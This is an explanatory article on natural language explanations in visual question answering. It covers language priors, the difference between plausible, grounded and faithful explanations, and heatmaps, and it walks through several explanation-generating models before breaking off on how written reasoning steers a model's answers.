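# Natural language explanations in visual question answering: what they are meant to reveal and why black-box models need them

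## What does a visual question answering model do, and why is it called a black box?

In visual question answering (VQA), an artificial intelligence model receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language, and returns an answer. Some models also give a reason for the answer in a sentence or two. Researchers call this text a natural language explanation, and the field that studies it VQA-NLE. *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (Yeh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of these explanations as making black-box models more transparent. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe, but nobody can readily follow how it gets from one to the other.

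Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, ask their model "Is this a healthy meal?" about two photographs. It answers "no" for a hot dog with toppings and "yes" for a meal with plenty of vegetables. Because the question is the same both times, the difference in the answers must come from the photographs.

### From image and question to answer

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the free-form version of the task in *VQA* and built a dataset that much of the early work relied on. They showed crowd workers a photograph and asked for a question that would stump a smart robot but that any person looking at the scene could answer easily. They collected about 614,000 questions on 204,721 photographs, and ten people answered each question. Nearly nine in ten of the answers were a single word. A model's answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten people gave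 it, two thirds if two did, and one third if only one did.

Their best model processed the image and the question separately and joined them late. Take the hot dog. An image encoder, here a neural network called VGGNet that its makers had trained to classify photographs, turns the picture into a list of 4,096 numbers. A question encoder turns "Is this a healthy meal?" into a second list. It is an LSTM, a type of network that takes in a sentence word by word and updates a running summary as it goes. Further layers bring both lists to the same length, 1,024 numbers, and the model multiplies them position by position. The product depends on image and question together. A small classifier then converts it into a probability for each of 1,000 possible answers, and the most probable one is the output. In symbols, with v for the image list and u for the question list:

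p = softmax(g(v ⊙ u))

Here ⊙ is the position-by-position multiplication, g is the classifier, and softmax rescales its scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The 1,000 answers were the most frequent ones in the training data and covered 82.67% of the answers people had given. The model could not produce any other answer. It also could not write sentences, so a system of this type needs a separate component to explain its answers.

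Today's systems are mostly vision-language models (VLMs), networks that take images and text as input and produce text. According to *From Pixels to Words* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), existing VLMs largely share one modular design, consisting of an image encoder, a small adapter and a large language model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical example. The encoder computes features for small patches of the picture, and the adapter compresses each two-by-two block of features into one "visual token", a list of numbers in the format that the language model uses for words and pieces of words. In the previous Qwen generation, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", so the language model receives the image of the hot dog as a series of extra tokens alongside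 the question.

The amount of image detail that reaches the language model varies. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the limit ranges from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image, depending on the setting. One version of Gemma 4 has no image encoder and converts raw squares of 48 by 48 pixels into language-model input with a single matrix multiplication.

The answer then comes out as text, one token at a time. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, sets out the rule. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it and, in a VLM, on the image as well:

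p(t₁, …, tₙ | image, question) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, image, question)

The model picks a token, appends it to the context and computes the next. After producing "No", it can continue with "because it is a hot dog with toppings" by the same procedure. This makes explanations easy to generate, but the words after "because" are also just probable text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that they describe the computation that produced "No".

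These models answer questions well. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people and 20 vision-language models the same 960 image-question pairs, each with two possible answers. When people read the question first and viewed the image for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right, and six of the models beat them. When people saw the image for only 80 milliseconds and then read the question, they got 66.9% right, and thirteen models did better.

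### Why the weights give no reason

Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, complained that users perceive systems like these as "inscrutable black boxes". They wrote a VQA model as a learned function, a = f_w(i, q), where i is the image, q the question, a the answer and w the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They wanted to know which words in q and which pixels in i supported a given answer.

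These models are called black boxes mainly because their calculations consist of numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning. Companies also keep the weights of many models secret, but the problem remains even with an open model, whose weights anyone can download to rerun every multiplication that led to "no". Suppose that, in the small 2015 model, position 417 of the combined list is unusually high for the hot dog photograph. That position may respond to sausages, to brown things, to questions that begin with "Is this", or to some mixture that no English word covers, and the classifier combines it with 1,023 others before producing an answer. The largest Qwen3-VL model has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token. Training adjusted the parameters together to make the wanted output more probable, and nobody entered a rule such as "hot dogs are unhealthy". Someone with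 a complete record of the calculations could confirm that the output is "no" but still be unable to tell whether the sausage, the table behind it or the word "healthy" made the difference.

Specialists are in much the same position, though they are making progress. Anthropic's interpretability researchers write on their *Transformer Circuits Thread* page, of large language models in general, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a method for extracting parts of a VLM's internal computation as a graph, but describes how VLMs tie visual features to tokens and reason across picture and text as largely unknown. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) traced which image tokens causally drive a VLM's output and found that highly influential ones often lie outside the target region. An answer about the hot dog may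 therefore depend on parts of the picture that don't show the hot dog, contrary to what common sense suggests. A heatmap, which marks the regions a method rates as important, can reveal such cases but doesn't show what the model took from those regions.

### A correct answer may owe nothing to the image

When a model's inner workings can't be read, its correct answers to questions about photographs don't prove that it is using the photographs. Agrawal and colleagues trained a version of their model on the questions alone, and it scored 50.39%, against 57.75% for the full model. The image therefore added about seven points to the model's score. It added more than forty points for people, who scored 40.81% without it and 83.30% with it.

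The question-only model did better than people who had to guess without seeing the image, presumably because it had learned patterns in this dataset that they had not. On questions beginning "How many", accuracy was lower with the image (40.33%) than from the question alone (43.78%).

Researchers call this a language prior, meaning a tendency to answer from the question's wording or general knowledge, whatever the image shows. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports how well such guessing works on the 2015 dataset. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that start with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that start with "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a" scores 87%. These patterns arise partly because the world is regular (most bananas are yellow) and partly because of how the questions were collected.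 Crowd workers wrote them while looking at the photograph, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless there is one.

Models exploited these regularities. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016) reports that models at the time often settled on an answer after reading half the question, and often gave the same answer to a question across different images.

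Relying on a prior can be reasonable, as when someone guesses that a banana they can't see is yellow. But a correct "yellow" counts the same whether the model got it from the picture or from the wording of the question, so accuracy doesn't show whether the model used the picture.

Goyal, Khot and colleagues addressed this problem by creating a second version of the dataset, VQA v2. For each image, question and answer, they showed a crowd worker the 24 most similar images in the collection and asked the worker to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new image. The result is a complementary pair, two similar images with the same question but different answers, like the two meals in the hot dog example. A model that receives only the question must give the same answer for both images, so it gets at least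 one wrong.

Models trained on the old data scored lower on the balanced data. The question-only model dropped from 48.21% to 41.40%, and the best model, which won the 2016 VQA challenge, dropped from 60.36% to 54.22%. The best model's drop may partly reflect the difficulty of telling similar-looking images apart, but that can't explain the question-only model's drop, because it never received an image.

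A count over pairs is more telling than either. One well-known model of the time, trained on the old data, gave the same answer for both images in 59.9% of the pairs and got both right in only 13.5%. Training on the balanced data changed these figures to 49.4% and 17.7%, a limited improvement.

The balancing did not remove the priors either. A guess can still be right for one image of a pair, and the workers found no suitable second image for 22% of the questions. A typical case was "What color is the banana?", where none of the 24 neighboring images showed a banana of another color. The method therefore tends to fail where the prior is strongest. The problem has also persisted since 2016. In the tests in *MIRAGE* (2026), four frontier models kept 70 to 80% of their benchmark accuracy when the images were removed.

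### Plausible, grounded and faithful

The answer does not show how the model produced it, and the weights do not show this in a form people can use. Another option is to have the system generate an explanation, which here means text that gives a reason for its answer. Whether an explanation is good depends on what the reader wants from it, and three properties are easy to confuse.

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing as a reason for the answer. It is grounded if what it says about the image is true. It is faithful if it accurately reports the reasoning that led the model to the answer. The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness follows the definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020).

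Imagine a model that answers "no" to "Is this a healthy meal?" whatever the photograph shows, because most questions with that wording had the answer "no" in its training data. Its developers know this, having tried hundreds of photographs. Given the hot dog, it answers "no", which is correct. It might then offer any of these explanations:

| Explanation of "no" | Plausible? | Grounded? | Faithful? |
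|---|---|---|---|
| "Because the hot dog comes with French fries." (The photograph shows no fries.) | Yes, until the reader checks the photograph | No | No |
| "Because it is a hot dog with toppings." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Because questions worded like this usually have the answer no." | No, as a reason why the meal is unhealthy | Makes no claim about the image | Yes |

The fries are the lesser problem, since anyone who looks at the photograph can see the mistake. The explanation about toppings is harder to catch because it is true, and a person might well give the same reason. But the hot dog played no part in the model's answer, since the model still answers "no" when the developers substitute the plate of vegetables. The same explanation would be faithful if it came from a model whose answer did depend on the hot dog. Faithfulness is a relation between the text and the computation behind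 the answer, so comparing the text with the photograph cannot establish it.

The model that Park and colleagues built changed its answer to "yes" for the photograph of vegetables, so the wording of the question alone cannot have determined the answer. But this doesn't show that the hot dog was decisive, because any other difference between the two photographs could have caused the change.

An explanation can also be faithful to the model's reasoning but false about the image. If a model answers "no" because it mistakes strips of onion for French fries, then "because there are French fries" accurately describes its mistaken reason. Someone trying to repair the model would learn more from that explanation than from a true remark about toppings.

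*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns against treating plausibility as a sign of faithfulness. Its example is a component that learns from human-written explanations to produce text about another component's decision. Such text tends to be plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful, which may be the worst combination when the decision has legal consequences. Faithfulness is also much harder to measure than plausibility. Readers can report whether an explanation convinces them, but the model's decision process is not directly observable, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. Researchers must rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

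## What is a written explanation meant to reveal, and to whom?

Researchers usually want explanations for one of four reasons: to help users decide whether to trust an answer, to help developers find the cause of a mistake, to expose a bias the model picked up in training, or to make it possible to hold someone accountable for a decision. One explanation rarely does all four, because its readers start with different knowledge and have different decisions to make.

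### Users, including those who can't see the image

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) write in *Generating Visual Explanations* that people are more likely to trust a system that can show them how its prediction fits the visible evidence. Their system names the species of a bird in a photograph and adds a sentence of explanation, which must be true of that photograph and mention features that set the species apart from others. A description of a large bird with a white neck and a black back fits a western grebe, but it also fits a Laysan albatross. Mentioning the grebe's red eye gives the user a reason to choose the grebe over the albatross. Similarly, "because there is food on the plate" may be true of the hot dog photograph but gives no reason to call the meal unhealthy.

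An explanation should help users trust correct answers more than incorrect ones, so it should contain something that tends to look wrong when the answer is wrong. A specific claim about the image, such as the one about French fries, serves this purpose for sighted users because they can check it against the photograph.

Blind users can't make this check, and they are among the people with most to gain from VQA. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Danna Gurari and colleagues, 2018) presents more than 31,000 questions that blind people asked about photographs they took with their phones. Suppose a blind person asks whether some milk is out of date and hears "No, because the label says June 12". If the model read the label correctly, this is more useful than a bare "no", because the person can compare the date with when they bought the milk. If the model invented the date, the explanation makes a dangerous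 answer more convincing. *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (Haley MacLeod and colleagues, 2017) reports that blind participants trusted automatic captions heavily and filled in details to reconcile a wrong caption with its context. The system therefore has to make sure an explanation is grounded in the image before giving it to a blind user. The explanation should also mention what the model could not make out, such as a blurred or half-hidden label.

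### Developers

A developer can usually see the image and already knows the right answer, but wants to learn how the model will behave on other images. Suppose that most of the unhealthy meals in the training photographs came on paper plates, and the model answers "no" to the hot dog because of the paper plate. Researchers call this a shortcut, a cue that goes along with the right answer in the training data without being a reason for it. A useful explanation has to mention the paper plate, even though it is a bad reason to call a meal unhealthy.

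Likewise, if a language prior determined the answer, the explanation should mention the question's wording. Systems that learn from human-written explanations are unlikely to mention it, because people explain why an answer is correct rather than how a model reached it.

Explanations of wrong answers may not show developers what caused the error, although they look especially promising for that purpose. Park and colleagues also trained their system to name the activity in a photograph, and in one case it wrongly answered "vacuuming". Its heatmap marked an object that resembled a vacuum cleaner, and its text gave a matching reason. A developer might conclude that the model had misidentified the object, but the part of the system that writes the explanation receives the answer as an input. Given "vacuuming", it may pick out something like a vacuum cleaner and mention it, even if the part that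 chose the answer had relied on the carpet.

Park and colleagues point to a further sign that the two parts are consistent. When the explaining part received the system's own answers, some of them wrong, instead of the correct ones, its sentences became less similar to human explanations of the correct answers. Their CIDEr score, which measures shared wording, fell from 58.7 to 22.0 for activities and from 73.4 to 71.3 for VQA. This is good evidence that the explanation depends on the answer, but a developer needs the explanation to depend on the cause of the answer, which is a stronger requirement.

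### Auditors and people affected by a decision

An auditor checks from outside whether a system works properly and whether its owner uses it lawfully. They need to know which inputs influenced a decision, whether an impermissible one such as skin color was among them, and what the people in charge did with the model's output. They also need a way to verify all this, because the company supplying the explanation benefits from a favorable one. A single fluent sentence is little help with this, and even a faithful explanation of one decision can't rule out discrimination across thousands. An auditor would therefore also want records and the ability to run their own tests.

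*Article 86* of the European Union's AI Act, whose current wording is on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using AI. It covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of an AI system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that monitor students for cheating. If a school disqualified a student because a model answered "yes" to "Is this student using a phone?", the student could ask the school for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. The article does not require the model itself to write an explanation, and most everyday uses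 of VQA fall outside it. Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, but it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2, 2027. An amending regulation of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed the rules that classify and regulate the listed high-risk systems to that date without changing Article 86. The same regulation gives regulators stronger powers than individuals have, allowing the EU's AI Office to order companies under its supervision to provide access to their systems and explain them.

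### How a heatmap works

Heatmaps are the main alternative to written explanations, and some systems produce both. In the model that Park and colleagues built, an image network divides the photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and computes a list of features for each cell. The model combines each list with the question and gives the cell a score, s. It then converts the 196 scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the features:

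αₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

v = Σₖ αₖ fₖ

Here αₖ is the weight of cell k, fₖ is its list of features, and v is the summary of the image that the model uses for its answer. This procedure is called attention. Coloring each cell by its weight gives the heatmap. Other methods work on models without attention. They estimate how much an answer's score would change if a pixel changed slightly, or they cover parts of the image and record how the score changes.

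*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Cynthia Rudin, 2019) uses a photograph of a dog to illustrate that a heatmap shows which regions mattered but not what the model detected in them. For this photograph, the heatmap of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute".

### What words add

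A written explanation can name the property that mattered and the knowledge that connects it to the answer. One question in the dataset that Park and colleagues collected is "Can these people arrest someone?", and the human explanation for "yes" is that they are Vancouver police. A heatmap could mark the police banner on their motorcycles, but the reader would have to work out that the banner identifies the riders as police and that police can make arrests. For "Is this a zoo?", the model's explanation mentions animals in an enclosure, which tells the reader what makes a place a zoo.

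Some answers are better explained by a heatmap and others by text, and Park and colleagues give an example of each. Asked "Is the man leaning forward?" about a surfer, their model explains its answer with "because he is riding a wave". This is true but unhelpful, since surfers can lean either way. The heatmap conveys his posture more easily, because posture is hard to put into words. In the other example, the question is "Is it cloudy?" and the heatmap marks some patches of sky. The reader can't tell from these whether there are clouds, and it isn't even obvious whether a good heatmap should mark the whole sky. The text is more useful here because it can state directly that the sky is clear blue with no clouds, whereas a heatmap has no particular place to mark an absence.

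These two cases are hand-picked, so they illustrate the difference but do not show how often it occurs. They also concern only how well a reader can follow the reason. The model may have judged the weather by the brightness of the photograph, and the sentence about the blue sky would be just as easy to follow.

### Heatmaps can be unfaithful too

The heatmap comes from the model's own numbers. *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the same work, argues that the weights offer a view into the model's decision because the model ignores regions with very little weight. This is partly right, since a cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to v.

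But attention weights always add up to one, so the model produces a heatmap even when it answers from the question's wording alone. The features of each image cell also contain information about its surroundings, because earlier layers have mixed neighboring regions together. And a large weight doesn't show what later layers do with the features. In text models, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace (2019) found in *Attention is not Explanation* that very different attention weights could often lead to nearly the same prediction.

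Methods that don't use attention also have problems. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, which destroyed what the classifiers had learned. Faithful heatmaps should have changed drastically, but those from some popular methods barely changed, which suggests that they mostly traced outlines in the photograph.

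The 2016 system computes one heatmap when it chooses an answer and another when it writes the explanation, so it also matters which one a reader sees. In two photographs of skiers, the answering heatmap concentrates on the skis and legs, while the explaining heatmap marks other evidence that the text mentions. Park and colleagues conclude that the model may attend to different evidence when it decides and when it justifies its decision.

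Park and colleagues measured this difference in the 2018 version. They asked people to mark the regions that best justify each answer and compared these with the two heatmaps, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings of the cells and about 0 for unrelated ones. For VQA, the explaining heatmap scored 0.34 and the answering heatmap 0.22. For activities, the scores were 0.39 and 0.01. They count this as an improvement in pointing, which it is if the goal is to show a user the relevant evidence. But a developer who wants to know how the system chose its answer needs the answering heatmap, including the parts that look nothing like human judgment.

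### Justification and introspection

Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspection explanations from justification explanations. An introspection explanation describes how a model arrives at its output. In their example, a bird is a western grebe because "filter 2 has a high activation". A justification explanation describes how the visible evidence supports the output, for instance that the bird has red eyes. They built a system that produces justifications because these may be more useful to people without detailed knowledge of computer vision.

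Their training method follows from that choice. The sentence generator first learns to imitate descriptions that people had written of bird photographs. It also earns a reward for each sentence it produces:

R(w) = p(C | w)

Here w is the sentence, C is the correct species, and a separate network estimates the probability from the sentence alone, so the reward is high when a reader could guess the species from the text. The separate network picks the correct species out of 200 for only 22% of the human descriptions it had not seen before, but this provides enough of a signal to train on. The generator receives the classifier's image features and predicted species. But neither part of the training rewards it for mentioning the features that the classifier relied on, so a bird expert who had never heard of the classifier could write ideal explanations by this standard.

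Park and colleagues applied the distinction to VQA in 2016. They write that their system's text "may not directly reflect the model's decision process", and they treat the heatmaps as the introspective explanations. The 2018 version describes both the text and the pointing as justifying the answer post hoc, meaning after the system has chosen it.

An introspective explanation has to be faithful to what happened inside the model, whereas a justification can succeed by being plausible and grounded. Introspective explanations don't need technical vocabulary. "Because it has red eyes" would be one if the classifier had in fact relied on the eyes, and it would be much more readable than a remark about filter 2. The claim that explanations make a black box transparent is about what happened inside the model, so it needs introspection. Most of the early systems were built for justification, and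 evidence that readers like their explanations can't support that claim.

Justification is still useful. If the hot dog really is covered in fatty toppings, that is a reason to believe the answer "no", however the model reached it. Park and colleagues also note that people's explanations don't necessarily match their original reasoning, and we still find those useful. For a user with one question about one photograph, a true and relevant reason may be enough. Developers and auditors need more because they want to predict what the model will do with the next photograph.

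### Why not build a model that needs no explanation?

Rudin thinks that, for high-stakes decisions, researchers should stop explaining black boxes and instead build models whose workings people can follow. She argues that if an explanation matched everything the black box computes, it would amount to the model itself, and the black box would be unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and its reader can't tell which. She also disputes that interpretable models are generally less accurate, particularly for data whose features already have a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of previous convictions.

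Her first argument is strongest against explanations that claim to summarize a whole model. An explanation of a single answer can be incomplete and still true. "The answer would have been different without the hot dog" leaves out billions of calculations, but someone can test whether it is correct by editing the photograph. Her worry about omissions still applies, since the paper plate might have mattered just as much.

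Some VQA models are easier to interpret. *Neural Module Networks* (Jacob Andreas and colleagues, 2016) describes one that splits a question into steps and assigns each step to a small network, or module. For "What color is the tie?", one module finds the tie and passes its location to another, which names the color. If the answer is wrong, a developer can check the intermediate result to see whether the system found the tie.

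This works very well on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders, where *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Kexin Yi and colleagues, 2018) reached 99.8% accuracy. A designer can list every shape, color and spatial relation in those scenes in advance. Nobody can write such a list for all the questions people ask about photographs. "Is this a healthy meal?" has no obvious division into steps, and answering it takes knowledge about food that a general vision-language model has learned from enormous amounts of text and images. This is the main reply to Rudin in the case of VQA. The features in a photograph are pixels, which have no clear meaning individually, and the systems that handle open-ended questions best are opaque.

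The later *ViperGPT* (2023), by Dídac Surís, Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick, recovers some of the generality by having a language model write a short program for each question. The program calls existing vision models to find or compare objects. It is a true record of the steps that produced the answer, but the vision models and the language model that chose the steps are black boxes.

Even a readable structure can mislead. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian et al., 2020) examined what the modules in such networks produced and found that it differed from what their intended roles implied. A module called "find" may pass on something other than the object's location, because training rewards the network for the final answer. Also training the modules on correct intermediate results was one way to make them behave more as intended, but someone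 has to supply those results. That is feasible for a system that only answers whether a student is holding a phone. Rudin's advice is easiest to follow in cases like this, where the questions are few and the designers know them in advance.

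## How does a system produce its explanation, and what does it learn from?

VQA-NLE systems have mostly learned to explain from sentences that people wrote. The usual source is VQA-X, which Park and colleagues published with their 2018 model. The dataset has 32,886 question-answer pairs on 28,180 photographs, and 41,817 explanations that average just under nine words.

### What the annotators wrote

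Park and colleagues took the questions from the larger VQA datasets. They avoided ones like "What is the color of the banana?", because people struggle to explain how they recognize a color. They looked for questions that, by an earlier project's estimate, a person must be at least nine years old to answer. They also included 6,800 complementary pairs to check whether an explanation describes evidence in the particular photograph or just repeats what usually goes with that question.

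In the 2016 round of data collection, Park and colleagues gave each annotator a photograph, a question and its answer, and asked them to write the clause that would follow "because". For the question "What is the person doing?" and the answer "snowboarding", one annotator wrote "they are on a snowboard in snowboarding outfit".

The annotators therefore had to find a reason for an answer they had already been given. A training example consists of a photograph i, a question q, a correct answer a\* and a person's explanation x\*, none of which comes from the model being trained. Developers have used the same sentence about the same hot dog to train several networks, which may reach "no" in different ways. The sentence can be a good reason for the answer without correctly describing how any of the networks reached it.

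In *e-ViL*, Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) asked raters whether the VQA-X explanations justified their answers, and 91.4% of the ratings were "yes" or "weak yes". They also noticed that many of the explanations are easy to guess without the photograph. If the answer is that a woman is surfing, for example, "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard" is a safe guess. Guessing this way produces mistakes when the photograph is unusual, such as mentioning a person when the surfer is a dog.

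To test how well a system can write explanations without seeing the image, they trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on the question and answer alone. It scored 18.6 on METEOR, which measures how closely a sentence matches human wording. Park and colleagues' model, which receives the photograph, scored 19.7, and the best system in the comparison scored 22.1. METEOR is a rough measure (its correlation with the raters' judgments on VQA-X was 0.44), so the exact gaps don't mean much. But a system can evidently learn a good part of what there is to learn from this dataset without using the image.

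### PJ-X: answer, then look again

Park and colleagues call their model PJ-X, for "Pointing and Justification". It has one part for answering and another for explaining.

The answering part learns first, from the VQA v2 dataset. It summarizes the photograph by attention and picks one of 3,000 possible answers. Suppose it picks "no" for the hot dog. PJ-X turns this answer into a list of numbers and multiplies it into the combined features of image and question. From the result it computes a second set of weights, which is the explaining heatmap described earlier. It then uses these weights to make a new summary of the photograph, combines the summary with the question and the answer, and passes everything to an LSTM that writes the explanation word by word. In symbols, with x₁, x₂ and so on for the words of the explanation:

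a = the most probable answer under p(a | i, q)

p(x | i, q, a) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, i, q, a)

The LSTM receives the answer but not the first set of weights, which determined how much each part of the photograph counted toward "no". It then processes the photograph again to select something that fits the answer. If the system had relied on the paper plate to reach its answer, the LSTM's input would not directly show this.

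While training the explaining part, Park and colleagues either kept the answering part fixed or let it change a little. When the answering part is fixed, learning to explain can't affect the answers. They trained the explaining part only on correct answers, because the annotators explained only those. In use, it explains wrong answers the same way, as it did with "vacuuming".

### e-UG: a closer connection

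Kayser and colleagues built a system called e-UG that keeps the two parts but connects them more closely. An object detector first finds regions in the photograph, such as the hot dog and the plate. A network called UNITER takes in these regions and the words of the question. For each region and word, it produces a list of numbers that also reflects the other regions and words, so the list for "healthy" can contain information about the hot dog. UNITER uses these lists to predict the answer. GPT-2 then writes the explanation from the same lists, the text of the question and the predicted answer.

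GPT-2 can therefore use what UNITER has already computed about the photograph. Kayser and colleagues also trained the two parts together by adding up their errors:

L = L(answer) + L(explanation)

L is the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. With joint training, a poor explanation leads to adjustments in UNITER as well as in GPT-2. This had little effect on answer accuracy, which was 80.5% on VQA-X with joint training and 80.0% when UNITER learned only to answer.

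The connection lets the explanation draw on the basis of the answer, but the loss doesn't require it. The loss can be low as long as one part can get the right answer from the lists of numbers and the other can get a sentence like the annotator's. For example, UNITER could pass on one feature that encodes the wording of the question and another that encodes the sausage. The first could determine the answer while GPT-2 turns the second into text. Kayser and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem, and they list faithfulness as a question for future work.

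### NLX-GPT: one network writes both

Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, argued that using a separate model to explain the answer disconnects the explanation from the reasoning behind it. Their system has an image encoder and a single small language model, a compressed version of GPT-2. The language model receives the image features and the question, and generates a text such as "no because it is a hot dog with toppings". The answer is the beginning of that text. They first trained the language model to caption photographs, and then trained it on explanations.

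The loss treats answer and explanation as one sequence of words, w₁ to w_T:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, i, q)

Here θ stands for the weights of the language model. At each position, the model uses the photograph, the question and the preceding words of the correct text to assign a probability to every possible next word. The loss depends only on the probability assigned to the word that comes next in the correct text. If that word is "hot", it adds about 0.7 to the loss when the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 when the probability is only 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss over all examples.

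Suppose the imaginary model, which answers "no" to "Is this a healthy meal?" whatever the photograph shows, assigns high probabilities to the annotator's words about the hot dog. Its loss is then low, and a second model that really does base its "no" on the hot dog gets exactly the same loss if it assigns the same probabilities. If the first model began to explain its answer faithfully, by writing "because questions worded like this usually have the answer no", training would penalize it with a higher loss, since no annotator wrote that.

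Sammani and colleagues nevertheless call their model faithful, describing its explanations as "intrinsic" and connected to the reasoning process that predicts the answer. The claim has some merit, because each new word in a language model of this type can draw on the internal states the network computed for earlier words. When NLX-GPT writes "hot dog", it has access to much of the computation that led to "no", whereas the LSTM in PJ-X gets the finished answer and has to start again from the image features.

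But a model with access to the computation behind its answer doesn't necessarily use it when writing the explanation. The weights that generate explanations were earlier trained to generate captions, which don't report how the network answers questions. The network can also explain answers it didn't give. Sammani and colleagues point out that a user can add any other model's answer after the question and have NLX-GPT continue from there. The explanation may read just as well, although a different network produced the answer. So the ability to write a fitting reason doesn't depend on having produced the answer.

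Sammani and colleagues report failures in which the model's explanation doesn't support its answer. Asked "Is it raining?", the model wrote "no because the ground is wet and the sky is grey". Asked "Is it daytime?", it answered "yes because the man is standing in front of a kitchen stove". They suspect that the training loss is partly responsible, because it treats the answer as one word among many. They tried several remedies, including giving the answer more weight, but none helped. These examples show that a single network can produce an answer and a reason that don't fit each other, though they don't prove that the model's other explanations are unfaithful.

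Two of the three researchers, Sammani and Deligiannis, later described such explanations much more modestly. In a footnote in *Uni-NLX*, they say that "explanations" here refers to supplementary information about the predicted outcome, which the model learns through training, and not to the model's underlying decision process. That fits their new training data, which they made by having ChatGPT compose about 123,000 sets of a question, an answer and an explanation from written descriptions of photographs. ChatGPT didn't see the photographs or know how the model in training would answer.

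Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training*, followed the NLX-GPT format with a larger model that had already learned many other tasks. It writes an answer, the word "because" and an explanation. An identical model trained only to answer scored 93.1% on VQA-X, compared with 92.3% for the one that also explained. Learning to explain evidently wasn't needed for answering well, though both models might still have relied on sensible evidence. Human raters scored the model's explanations about as highly as the annotators', but Plüster and colleagues warn that such ratings measure plausibility and don't show whether the explanations are faithful.

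### Current models and the order of writing

Today's vision-language models can usually explain an answer without special training. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, note that a suitable prompt is enough. The models have learned from enormous amounts of text in which people constantly give reasons. This text is a much broader source than VQA-X, but it was also written by people and contains nothing about why this particular network answered "no" for this photograph.

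A user can ask for the answer and the explanation in either order. If the explanation comes second, the probability of the whole output is

p(a, x | i, q) = p(a | i, q) · p(x | a, i, q)

This is answer-first generation, and all the systems described so far work this way. The model generates "no" using only the photograph and the question, then generates an explanation that can depend on that answer. Deleting or replacing the explanation wouldn't change the answer, because the answer is already written. The same is true when someone receives only "no" and then asks "Why?" in a follow-up message. An answer-first explanation can still be faithful if the model draws on whatever led it to the answer.

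With the explanation first, the formula becomes

p(x, a | i, q) = p(x | i, q) · p(a | x, i, q)

Here the model writes its reasons before it answers, so the answer may depend on them. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) contains a typical pair of prompts for VQA. One tells the model to reply with only the chosen option, and the other tells it to think step by step first and "briefly describe the cues you would use to select the correct option".

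The two products are mathematically equal, because any joint probability can be split up in either order, but they describe two different ways of running a model, and the model's answers may differ between them. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) treats an immediate answer and an answer after a written rationale as two events with separate probabilities. Liang and colleagues ran models in both orders and found that the answers sometimes differed.

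Many recent models write their reasons before their answers without being asked. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual format, in which a pair of tags encloses the reasoning trace and the final answer comes after it. A VLM writes the trace token by token, like any other text, as *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) explains.

Developers often train such models with reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes a trace and an answer, and gets a reward if the answer is right. Unlike imitating annotators, this training favors traces that help the model get the answer. But it does not check whether the trace describes what happened inside the network, and a trace that merely accompanies a correct answer earns the same reward as one that helped produce it.

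### Text that steers the answer

Writing the reasons first can greatly affect the answer. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) showed this by asking which of two overlapping shapes was in front, using pairs of pictures with the shapes in opposite orders. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered immediately, swapping one picture for its twin had an effect of 62 points, on a scale where 0 means the answer ignores the image and 100 means it follows the image completely. Zhang then let the model write its reasoning about one picture, removed the concluding sentence, and swapped in the twin while keeping the rest of the text. The effect fell to 8 points, so the model was now answering mostly from its own text.

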